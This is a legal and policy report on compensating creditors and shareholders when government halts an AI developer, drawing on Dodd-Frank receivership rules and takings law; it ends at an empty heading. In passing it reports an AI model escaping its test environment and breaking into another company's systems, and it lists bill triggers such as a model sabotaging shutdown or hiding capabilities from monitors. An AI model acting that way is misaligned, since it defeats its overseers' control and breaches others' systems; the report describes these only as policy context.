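# Compensating creditors and investors when government halts an AI developer

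## Who loses money when an AI developer is stopped

When a government orders a company to stop its main business, the people who lent to the company, supplied it or bought its shares may lose money through no fault of their own. US law addresses this most fully in finance. If the government seizes a large finance company, it promises creditors at least as much as an ordinary liquidation would have paid them, and it charges other finance companies for any shortfall. No comparable rule covers developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their day. In June 2026 a US export order took two models made by the developer Anthropic off the market for more than two weeks. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would create a standing power to issue halt orders, which are binding orders that stop a developer from training, running or selling one or more models.

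### The claimants and their place in line

Anthropic is a well-documented example of who has money at stake, because it published many of its contracts when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Its creditors include both conventional lenders under a credit agreement and its own suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chipmaker Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent for chips. Anthropic normally adds the 9% annual interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so if it issued the full $42 billion of notes, the debt would grow by about $3.9 billion in a year. Amazon and Google both finance Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so a halt that cut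 revenue might also cut off new funding when creditors needed it.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for infrastructure and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and rented capacity that train and run AI models. Employees depend on the company for wages and, through its equity plans, for shares. More than 11,900 customers each brought in $100,000 or more over twelve months. If a model disappears, a business that has built its product on it can lose far more than the unused balance on its account.

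Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs ordinary liquidations, sets the order of payment when a company cannot pay everyone. Secured creditors, who can take a named asset if unpaid, come first, but only up to the value of that asset. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, followed by certain priority debts, such as taxes and, up to a cap, recent wages. Unsecured creditors, including holders of ordinary bonds, suppliers owed rent or fees, and most customers who paid in advance, share what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive money only after every creditor has been paid in full.

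Suppose a developer in liquidation owes $20 billion to a lender, secured by a stock of chips, and $100 billion to unsecured creditors. The chips sell for $15 billion, so the lender joins the unsecured creditors in claiming the remaining $5 billion. Everything else sells for $43 billion, and $1 billion of that goes to costs, wages and taxes. That leaves $42 billion for $105 billion of claims, or 40 cents on the dollar. The lender recovers $17 billion of its $20 billion, and the shareholders get nothing.

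If a halted developer stays solvent, perhaps because the order covers only one model or lasts only a few weeks, it still pays its creditors, and its shareholders bear the loss. A promise to compensate only creditors would then pay out nothing, however large that loss.

### The rule for finance companies

Congress wrote the financial rule after the crisis of 2008. In September of that year the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and panic spread through the markets. A day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer American International Group with an $85 billion loan. Officials wanted an alternative to both bankruptcy and rescue that would close a giant finance company quickly without using public money to pay its creditors. Congress supplied one in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, known as the Orderly Liquidation Authority. It lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation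 (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, take over a failing finance company whose collapse would endanger the financial system. As receiver, the FDIC sells the company's assets and pays the claimants. Under the purpose clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, creditors and shareholders will bear the company's losses, and the managers responsible for its condition will lose their jobs.

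A receiver with such powers might treat some creditors worse than a bankruptcy court would. Congress therefore added a no-worse-off guarantee, under which every creditor must receive at least what a chapter 7 liquidation would have paid. The guarantee covers losses caused by how the government closes the company, but not losses the company had already made. No administration has ever used the power, so no creditor has ever made a claim under the guarantee. It was also designed for companies that were already failing. An AI developer might be solvent and worth hundreds of billions of dollars when the government orders it to halt, in which case the order itself would cause most of the loss.

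The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts apply the clause to some regulations as well as to outright seizures, but government often owes nothing when a regulation only lowers a property's value.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials.

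On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the written order's arrival at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline reported by that single source. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

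The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed on sale. This complicates compensation for American customers, because they lost access when Anthropic decided how to comply, and a government lawyer could argue that the order did not apply to them.

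The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce regularly uses such letters to require licences for chip exports to China, but it had not previously treated remote use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal basis "novel and uncertain", since a person who types a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

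There is no public sign that anyone asked the government for compensation for those weeks, or received any. Anthropic did not mention compensation in the long account it published of the episode. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A lawyer could try to base a compensation claim on such a right, but Legion instead asked the court to cancel the order and bar its enforcement. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued.

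A loss is also hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter of the outage, by Rijo's figures, and its revenue rose 47% in the next quarter. But a short halt of two new models is weak evidence of what a long or complete halt would cost. Anthropic has told prospective investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could happen again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Anyone who buys the shares after that warning will find it harder to claim that a halt was unexpected.

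### Bills that would create a halting power

In June, Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would be a standby statute, a law passed in advance to give government a power it can use only in an emergency. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the June order, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law", and to a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

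The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer outsiders access to a model, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. Such companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop the model running, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents had occurred:

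- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- loss of control, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a model's flaws) or other structured testing do not count. This may exclude both events that Lieu's office cited. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into the behaviour they reported, and OpenAI described its model's escape as part of an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A lawyer could argue that a model that has broken out of its test environment is no longer in a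 structured test. Even so, the power looks narrower than the one Commerce assumed in June.

Once an incident qualifies, the Secretary could order any action proportionate to it, from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The listed actions do not mention training. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, which is a serious omission for claimants because the cost of a halt grows with its length.

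The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and its operating data. Lieu's office described preserving records as a way to learn from failures, but creditors and shareholders would also benefit. With the company's main asset intact, they could hope for a restart or a sale.

A company that broke the law's general requirements would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $184 million a day. For a company of that size, paying the fine might cost less than complying, though the Attorney General could also go to court to enforce the order. A developer that expects no compensation has more reason to resist.

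The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The sponsors included no clause on compensation, on contracts that a halted company can no longer perform, or on recovering the government's costs.

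Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate the ban or the pause. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so investors could not count on the weights surviving. The summary does not mention compensation. Few people would expect government to compensate a company that broke the law, but the pause would also stop law-abiding developers, whose investors would have a better claim.

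Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

A legislator who wanted to add the missing clause might start from the finance rule, and would first need to know how the FDIC is supposed to calculate what a liquidation would have paid. The next questions are when a halt order counts as a taking of property under the Constitution, and when a danger to the public excuses the government from paying. If the Constitution requires little, Congress must decide whether to pay investors more, which could reward reckless development. It must then choose a baseline for what would have happened without the order, because a company's value depends heavily on whether buyers in that scenario know about the danger. Idle chips and long cloud contracts need their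 own rules. Somebody must also fund the payments, and the AI industry has far fewer large companies to share the bill than finance does. Finally, Congress must choose who decides the claims and how fast, since some claimants may run out of cash within weeks.

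## How the liquidation-value guarantee works

Two provisions in section 5390 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, which sets out the FDIC's powers as receiver, create the no-worse-off guarantee. Subsection (d)(2) caps the FDIC's liability to anyone with a claim on the company at the amount that person would have received in a chapter 7 liquidation if the FDIC had never become receiver. Subsection (a)(7)(B) makes the same amount a minimum by providing that a creditor "shall, in no event, receive less".

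### One figure as both floor and ceiling

The liquidation value is both the least a creditor must receive and the most a creditor can demand. Suppose chapter 7 would have paid 60 cents on the dollar. A creditor who has received 50 cents can demand 10 more. A creditor who has received 60 can demand nothing more, even if the FDIC paid another creditor of the same rank in full or could have found a better buyer for the assets.

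Creditors may still get more than 60 cents if the receiver raises more than a liquidation would have. In an early rule on how it would use its powers, the FDIC (2011) took the view that creditors share the proceeds by rank, with the chapter 7 amount as a minimum. It is less clear whether they could sue for more than that minimum, because the cap covers the FDIC's liability in every capacity in which it acts.

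The cap lets the receiver move fast without facing lawsuits over every business decision, and the minimum limits what creditors can lose as a result. Creditors need a limit like this because the receiver's duties under the law Congress passed can conflict. It must seek the best return on the company's assets and also limit harm to the financial system. A quick sale might bring creditors the most money but push down prices for everyone else who holds similar assets. If the receiver sells slowly to protect the markets, creditors may recover less, but no less than the chapter 7 amount.

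That amount can be low because it assumes that the business closes. Large companies often use chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code instead, which lets them restructure their debts and keep operating. Creditors of a business worth saving might recover more under chapter 11, but they cannot claim the difference from the FDIC. Chapter 11 does not guarantee a higher payment, however. Lehman used it, and *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Massman, 2014) described the case as extremely lengthy and destructive of value.

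### The order of payment

Subsection (b)(1) ranks unsecured claims. The receiver pays each rank in full before it pays the next:

1. the receiver's own administrative expenses;
2. debts to the United States;
3. employees' recent wages, up to $11,725 each, adjusted for inflation;
4. recent contributions to employee benefit plans, within a similar limit;
5. general and senior debts, which include ordinary bonds and most suppliers' bills;
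6. subordinated debts, whose holders agreed to rank behind other lenders;
7. unpaid salaries of senior executives and directors;
8. shareholders.

If nobody will lend to the receivership on ordinary terms, the FDIC can offer new lenders a place ahead of the whole list.

The ranking resembles the one in chapter 7, but its second rank covers anything the company owes the federal government, whereas chapter 7 gives priority to taxes and some other public claims. General creditors could therefore receive less than in bankruptcy if the company had borrowed heavily from a federal agency. The guarantee would then matter even if the receiver sold every asset for a good price.

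Secured creditors keep their rights over particular assets under subsection (b)(5), and any shortfall becomes an unsecured claim, as in chapter 7. The House of Representatives' bill would have weakened this protection by making certain short-term lenders give up as much as 10% of their security if the company's assets could not repay the government, according to *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II* (Merrill, 2013), which combines testimony to Congress with a draft article. The final act only required a council of regulators to study the idea, and the council advised against it in July 2011.

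Title II did reduce some protection for creditors that also owe the company money. Such a creditor can often subtract one debt from the other, a right known as setoff. Bankruptcy law treats this right as a kind of secured claim, as Merrill noted. Under Title II, the FDIC may sell the company's assets free of setoff rights and leave the creditor with an unsecured claim that ranks just ahead of general debts. The guarantee should cover any resulting loss, since chapter 7 would have honoured the setoff. This could matter in AI, where some suppliers also finance the developer.

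Shareholders have no guaranteed minimum, only a claim that is paid last. The minimum in subsection (a)(7)(B) protects a "creditor", and section 5390 elsewhere instructs the FDIC to make sure that shareholders and unsecured creditors bear losses.

### Paying some creditors more than others

A receiver that wants to keep a business running until it finds a buyer may need to break the rule that creditors of the same rank receive the same share. If a supplier of essential software is paid only part of what it is owed, it may stop supplying, and the business could lose far more value than the amount of the unpaid bill.

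Subsection (b)(4) lets the FDIC treat creditors of the same rank differently when it decides that this is necessary to get more for the assets, limit losses on a sale or keep essential operations going. Every creditor of that rank must still receive at least the chapter 7 amount. Subsection (d)(4) also lets the FDIC make extra payments, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, when these would reduce its losses as receiver. No creditor may receive more than the face value of a proven claim, and an extra payment to one creditor doesn't entitle the others to the same.

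Investors feared that the FDIC would use these powers to favour lenders with influence in the markets. The FDIC responded in its 2011 rule by barring extra payments to shareholders, holders of subordinated debt, and holders of unsecured senior bonds with terms longer than 360 days. Its examples of creditors who might qualify included a utility with a local monopoly and a vendor whose hardware the company could not replace. Short-term lenders remain eligible in principle, but the FDIC called payments to them highly unlikely and required a board vote for any such payment. Within 60 days of becoming receiver, it must also report to Congress which claimants it treated differently, how much it paid them and why.

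Suppose a finance company owes $100 billion to unsecured creditors of equal rank. A Chapter 7 liquidation would have raised $60 billion for them, or 60 cents on the dollar. The receiver pays essential suppliers their $10 billion in full and has $48 billion left for the other creditors, who are owed $90 billion. They get 53 cents on the dollar. Chapter 7 would have given them $54 billion, so the FDIC owes them a top-up payment of $6 billion. It can borrow that money from the Treasury and, if necessary, recover it later from other finance companies.

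| | Chapter 7 raises $60bn | Receiver raises $58bn | Receiver raises $64bn | Receiver raises $70bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential suppliers (claims of $10bn) | $6bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Other creditors (claims of $90bn) | $54bn | $48bn | $54bn | $60bn |
| Other creditors' cents on the dollar | 60 | 53 | 60 | 67 |
| Top-up payment | none | $6bn | none | none |

Only $2 billion of the top-up reflects lost value, because the receiver raised $58 billion and a liquidation would have raised $60 billion. The other $4 billion is what the suppliers received beyond their chapter 7 share. To pay the suppliers in full without owing anyone a top-up, the receiver has to raise at least $4 billion more than a liquidation would. If it preserves $70 billion of value, the other creditors receive 67 cents on the dollar and have no further claim, even though the suppliers were paid in full. Shareholders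 get nothing in any of these cases.

### A liquidation that never happened

The $6 billion depends on an estimate of what creditors would have recovered in a hypothetical chapter 7 bankruptcy. If that estimate were 53 cents instead of 60, the FDIC would owe no top-up. The FDIC makes the first estimate when it decides creditors' claims, and it has a reason to aim low because every top-up adds to the costs it must recover. Creditors have the opposite incentive, and any who disagree can sue in federal district court, where the FDIC has acknowledged that the judge owes its decision no deference. Court review is a meaningful safeguard, but the judge would have to choose between rival experts' estimates for a sale that never took place.

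Subsection (d)(2) also sets no date for the hypothetical liquidation. Congress did set a date in the next paragraph of the U.S. Code, which fixes the entitlement of a failed broker's customers as of the close of business on the day the FDIC becomes receiver. For collateral, the FDIC adopted a rule that uses the day of its appointment, then asked for comments on whether the previous day might be better when markets are volatile. Prices can fall sharply on the news that the government has seized a large company, so moving the date by one day could be worth billions of dollars to creditors.

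The assumed state of the economy may change the guaranteed minimum by an even larger amount. Congress reserved Title II for companies whose ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Merrill asked whether the FDIC should therefore assume that the liquidation would take place during a financial collapse, a question that the law professors Douglas Baird and Edward Morrison had raised earlier. In a collapse, few buyers have money and assets sell for very little. If the company in the example would have raised only $30 billion in such conditions, the minimum would be 30 cents on the dollar, and creditors who received 53 cents would already have more than the guarantee requires.

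The alternative is to take the economy as it stands once the FDIC has stepped in and, ideally, prevented the panic. Merrill suggested that this might avoid undue speculation, but did not settle the matter. Subsection (d)(2) refers to what creditors would have received if the FDIC "had not been appointed receiver". This wording seems to favour the harsher assumption, which would make the guarantee worth least in the most severe crises.

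Creditors cannot use the guarantee to block the FDIC's actions, because subsection (e) bars courts from restraining the receiver and limits any remedy to money. Merrill also found no provision for court review of the FDIC's decision that unequal treatment is necessary. Damages may be enough for a bondholder, who wanted only money from the company, but they do little for a small supplier that runs out of cash while waiting for a judgment.

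No court has yet had to resolve any of this. The FDIC has long experience with failed banks, and Merrill traced the chapter 7 standard to a similar limit in bank receivership law, so the agency has some practice at estimating what a liquidation would have paid. But Congress created Title II for companies that ordinary procedures could not handle, so the bank cases may be a poor guide to how large the disputes would be.

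### Constitutional objections

Most of the constitutional criticism is about how a receivership begins. If a company's board does not consent, the Treasury Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington in secret. The judge has 24 hours to rule and may examine only two of the Secretary's seven findings: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company. The judge can reject those findings only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that favours the government. If the judge does not rule in time, the receivership begins automatically. Anyone who discloses the case can go to prison for up to five years.

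Merrill, a professor at Columbia Law School, argued that these rules violate the constitutional right to due process. In an emergency, government can sometimes take property first and hold a hearing afterwards, but the hearing must be prompt and fair. Title II provides a hearing beforehand that creditors do not know about, and gives them no real chance to contest the takeover afterwards. Merrill also thought that the procedure forces judges to rubber-stamp the executive's decision, and that the ban on disclosure probably breaches the First Amendment.

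The Constitution allows Congress to pass "uniform" bankruptcy laws. Critics also argue that Title II isn't uniform, because officials can choose which companies go through it and the FDIC can pay similar creditors different amounts. Eleven states made this argument, among others, when they joined a lawsuit brought by the State National Bank of Big Spring, Texas.

The government replied that the FDIC would pay creditors unequally only in narrow circumstances, such as paying a utility to keep the power on. Merrill conceded that if the courts read the power that narrowly, much of the states' argument about unequal treatment would fail. The FDIC's 2011 rule also supports a narrow reading, though a later board could rewrite it. The guarantee helps the government's case too, because a creditor who receives less than another must still receive at least as much as in bankruptcy. But it does not answer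 the complaint that officials can choose which companies to put through the process.

Other scholars thought Title II departed less from bankruptcy law. Massman argued that most of its departures serve financial stability, and quoted Baird and Morrison's view that the new receivership incorporates basic bankruptcy principles. Baird and Morrison also found possible objections to the law unpersuasive, according to Mondaq's *Will Dodd Frank Act End Up in Supreme Court*.

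In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the states' challenge without deciding whether Title II was constitutional, since no one had yet used it. In *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014), Thomas and Margaret Merrill had expected challenges brought before the law was used to struggle for this kind of reason. They warned that the constitutional test would probably come during a crisis, when a court fight would add to the panic the law was meant to contain.

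Under their proposal, officials would appoint the receiver themselves, and a court would then review the decision in full. The AI Kill Switch Act roughly follows this order, with court review only after the halt. It therefore avoids the secret 24-hour hearing, which drew the strongest objections to Title II.

### Why regulators did not use the power in March 2023

Regulators last had an opportunity to use Title II in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion of assets, announced on Wednesday, March 8 that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and regulators closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday they had promised to protect all depositors there and at a second failed bank, including those with more money than deposit insurance covers. The Federal Reserve also set up an emergency lending programme for the whole banking system.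 Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund around $20 billion.

Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, gives two reasons why regulators turned to a rescue. A receivership deals with one company at a time, so it cannot reassure people who are worried about every bank. In the first days of a panic, officials also cannot easily tell whether the problem is limited to one bank or affects the whole system. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at all banks, and depositors elsewhere were starting to withdraw money. Wealthy investors were publicly demanding a rescue and officials had little time to think, so they preferred methods that had worked before to one that nobody had tried.

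Silicon Valley Bank's failure is an imperfect test of Title II, which excludes insured banks because the FDIC can already close them under older law. The FDIC used that law to take over the bank, and only the bank's parent company could have gone through Title II.

Zhang's comparison with Switzerland is more telling. Swiss regulators approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans a year before the bank collapsed, calling them "effective and ready to implement". When it collapsed, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. The government wiped out about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, while the bank's shareholders still received something. Swiss law differs from American law, but the case shows that officials may abandon the planned process, and with it the published order of payment that creditors rely on.

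Zhang recommends extending the US regime to smaller companies, perhaps those with $25 billion of assets, so that regulators can practise when less is at stake. That would be hard to copy in AI, where only a few companies build frontier models. But officials may be less reluctant to halt an AI developer than to use Title II, which normally requires two-thirds votes from the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, then a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to one Secretary, and officials were willing to act in June 2026 without such a law. The first claims under a compensation rule for AI might therefore come much sooner than under the finance rule, which has gone unused for 16 years.

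### A rule for companies that are already failing

An AI developer could not go through Title II as it stands. The law covers financial companies, and most businesses other than banks qualify only if at least 85% of their revenue or assets come from financial activities. Congress could copy section 5390 into a new statute, but the default requirement would be a deeper problem. The Treasury Secretary must find that a company is in default or in danger of default before the FDIC can become receiver, and a halted AI developer may be neither.

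The chapter 7 comparison depends on that finding. Subsection (d)(2) bases the comparison on what creditors would have received if the FDIC had not been appointed receiver and the company had been liquidated. Those two assumptions are consistent for a failing company, because without a receiver it would probably have gone bankrupt anyway. But a healthy developer would have kept paying its debts if the government had never issued the halt order, so assuming a liquidation contradicts what would have happened without government intervention.

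Suppose a developer owes $100 billion to unsecured creditors and is worth $400 billion as a working business before debts. If it closed, its chips, buildings and other assets would sell for only $60 billion. The day before a halt order, the creditors can expect full payment and the shareholders' stake is worth $300 billion. The order then bankrupts the company, and the creditors recover 60 cents on the dollar. Investors lose $340 billion in total, including $40 billion lost by creditors. If the law copied the finance rule, the government would owe them no top-up, because the creditors received what a liquidation would have paid and the shareholders never had a guarantee.

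## When a halt order counts as a taking

The investors in that example would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which they could do even if the halting statute did not mention compensation. The Tucker Act lets a specialist federal court hear constitutional claims against the United States. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Congress does not remove the right to bring such a claim just by leaving compensation out of a later law. The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause, but a halted developer could still sue. It could not use the claim to keep its models running, because courts will not block an authorised taking when the owner can sue for payment afterwards.

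Judges deciding a takings claim first ask whether the claimant lost any property, and then whether the government seized it or only restricted its use. The government must nearly always pay for a seizure. It must pay for a restriction only if the restriction destroys all of the property's value or fails a vaguer test with three factors. An otherwise good claim can still fail if the government was responding to an emergency or preventing a dangerous use of property.

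### What a developer and its investors own

Chips, buildings and cash are plainly property. Valid contracts are too, although a government that makes a contract useless has not necessarily taken it. A lender's right to particular collateral is also property. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over a shipbuilder's unfinished boats and left unpaid suppliers unable to enforce their claims on the materials. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation.

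Unsecured creditors and shareholders are in a weaker position because a halt order lowers the value of their bonds and shares without taking them. The company would usually have to bring the claim and would receive any award. If it were bankrupt, the award would go to its creditors before its shareholders.

A developer's most valuable property is probably its models' weights. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for weights. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical training process. Patents cover only specific inventions, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how.

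The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The owner's power to keep others out matters most. Once others can use the secret, the owner has lost the property, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

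A halt order stops a developer from running its model but doesn't let anyone else use it, so the government could argue that the developer still has the essential part of its property. The developer could reply that a secret is valuable for the lead it gives over competitors, and that AI models lose their lead quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, imagined the government forcing a developer to hand over a model, and guessed that the model would fall behind the best commercial systems within a quarter. A model shelved under a halt order would fall behind just as fast.

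In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI claimed that the law was a taking of its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI's appeal was still pending when Musser wrote in June. The case is about publishing secrets, so it does not settle whether a halt order takes them. But a halted developer would at least be able to identify what it had lost more easily than xAI could.

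### Seizing a mine and closing a mine

During the Second World War, the US government seized coal mines and closed gold mines. The Supreme Court later held that the seizure of a coal mine was a taking that required compensation (United States v. Pewee Coal Co., 1951), but that the order closing gold mines was not (United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co., 1958).

In May 1943 the government took possession of most of the country's coal mines to prevent a national strike. Mine officials had to act as its agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!" The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 while the government was in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the seizure was a taking, but they disagreed about compensation. Four thought the government should bear the losses of a business it had chosen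 to run. Justice Reed thought it should bear only the losses it had caused, and the other four would have awarded nothing. The company received $2,241.26, about 6% of its loss, which a lower court had awarded mainly for a wage increase the government had backed.

The gold mines closed because the War Production Board, which managed scarce resources, issued an order in October 1942 classing them as nonessential. The Board wanted to save equipment and hoped the miners would move to mining copper and other metals needed for the war. Owners had to stop new digging within seven days and nearly all other work within 60. They kept their mines and machinery, though for some months they needed permission to sell the equipment. The Board revoked the order in June 1945.

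In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had ordered closed during World War II. The Court reasoned that officials had not occupied or used the mines, and that the losses were incidental to a lawful regulation of wartime resources. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if it lost. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the practical result for the owners was the same as if the government had temporarily taken possession of the mines.

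A halt order usually resembles the gold mine order much more than the coal seizure, because the developer keeps its servers, staff and weights. The government's case might even be stronger than in 1942, since nobody thought gold mines were dangerous. But the war influenced the Court's decision, and the gold was still in the ground when the war ended, whereas a model that sat idle for 33 months would be worth very little.

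A halt order is more likely to require compensation if the government seizes property as well as banning an activity. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for raisins it required growers to hand over under a price-support program. The rule on physical seizures therefore covers movable goods as well as land. If officials took a developer's chips or its only copies of the weights, the government would probably have to pay even if it never used them.

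The government might answer that developers accept such conditions in return for a licence to sell their models. It made a similar argument in *Horne*, relying on the pesticide case. The Court replied that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit, but selling raisins is not. A frontier model is arguably more like the pesticide than the raisins, but no federal law yet requires a general licence to sell frontier models.

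In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the rule on physical takings to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It exempted reasonable safety inspections required as a condition of a permit. If Congress introduced licences, that exception would probably cover an official who visited a data centre to check that a model was off, but it would not cover one who moved in to run the servers.

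The ruling that may help halted developers most is *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a case about evictions. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords sued for compensation, and the government argued that an unauthorised act could not be a taking. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in takings cases against the federal government, rejected that argument and revived the lawsuit. It held that the CDC had acted in good faith within its normal duties, and that forcing landlords to house tenants who did not pay could be a physical taking.

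The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 also had a doubtful legal basis. After *Darby*, the government would struggle to avoid paying for such an order by showing that its officials had misread the export laws. The part of the ruling about unwanted tenants is less useful to a developer, because a halt order does not force it to let anyone in. The Supreme Court left the reach of *Cedar Point* unsettled in June 2025, when it declined to hear a challenge to a similar eviction ban in Los Angeles, although Justice Thomas wanted to take the case.

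### When a restriction destroys all value

A developer that still holds its property can try the total-loss rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned building homes on them. A trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

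Sealed weights seem to fit the *Lucas* rule on property that loses all economic use, since a model that nobody may run earns nothing. However, the Court in *Lucas* treated personal property differently from land. It said owners of goods should know that a new rule might make them worthless, at least if their only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. The Court repeated this distinction in *Horne*, though it held that seizing goods is a taking just as seizing land is.

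Lower-court judges disagree about how far the total-loss rule extends. Musser described *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which two appeal judges agreed to strike down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, but for different reasons. One thought that disclosure wiped out the companies' trade secrets and applied the total-loss rule. The other would have limited that rule to land and found that the law failed the three-factor test.

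A developer would also have to persuade the judge to consider the weights separately from the rest of its business. Courts generally measure a restriction's effect on the whole property, not just on the part that suffers most. In the earlier example, the order reduces a $400 billion company to $60 billion of chips, buildings and other assets. If the relevant property is the whole business, it has lost 85% of its value and the total-loss rule does not apply, but the loss may be complete if the court considers the weights alone.

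### The three-factor test

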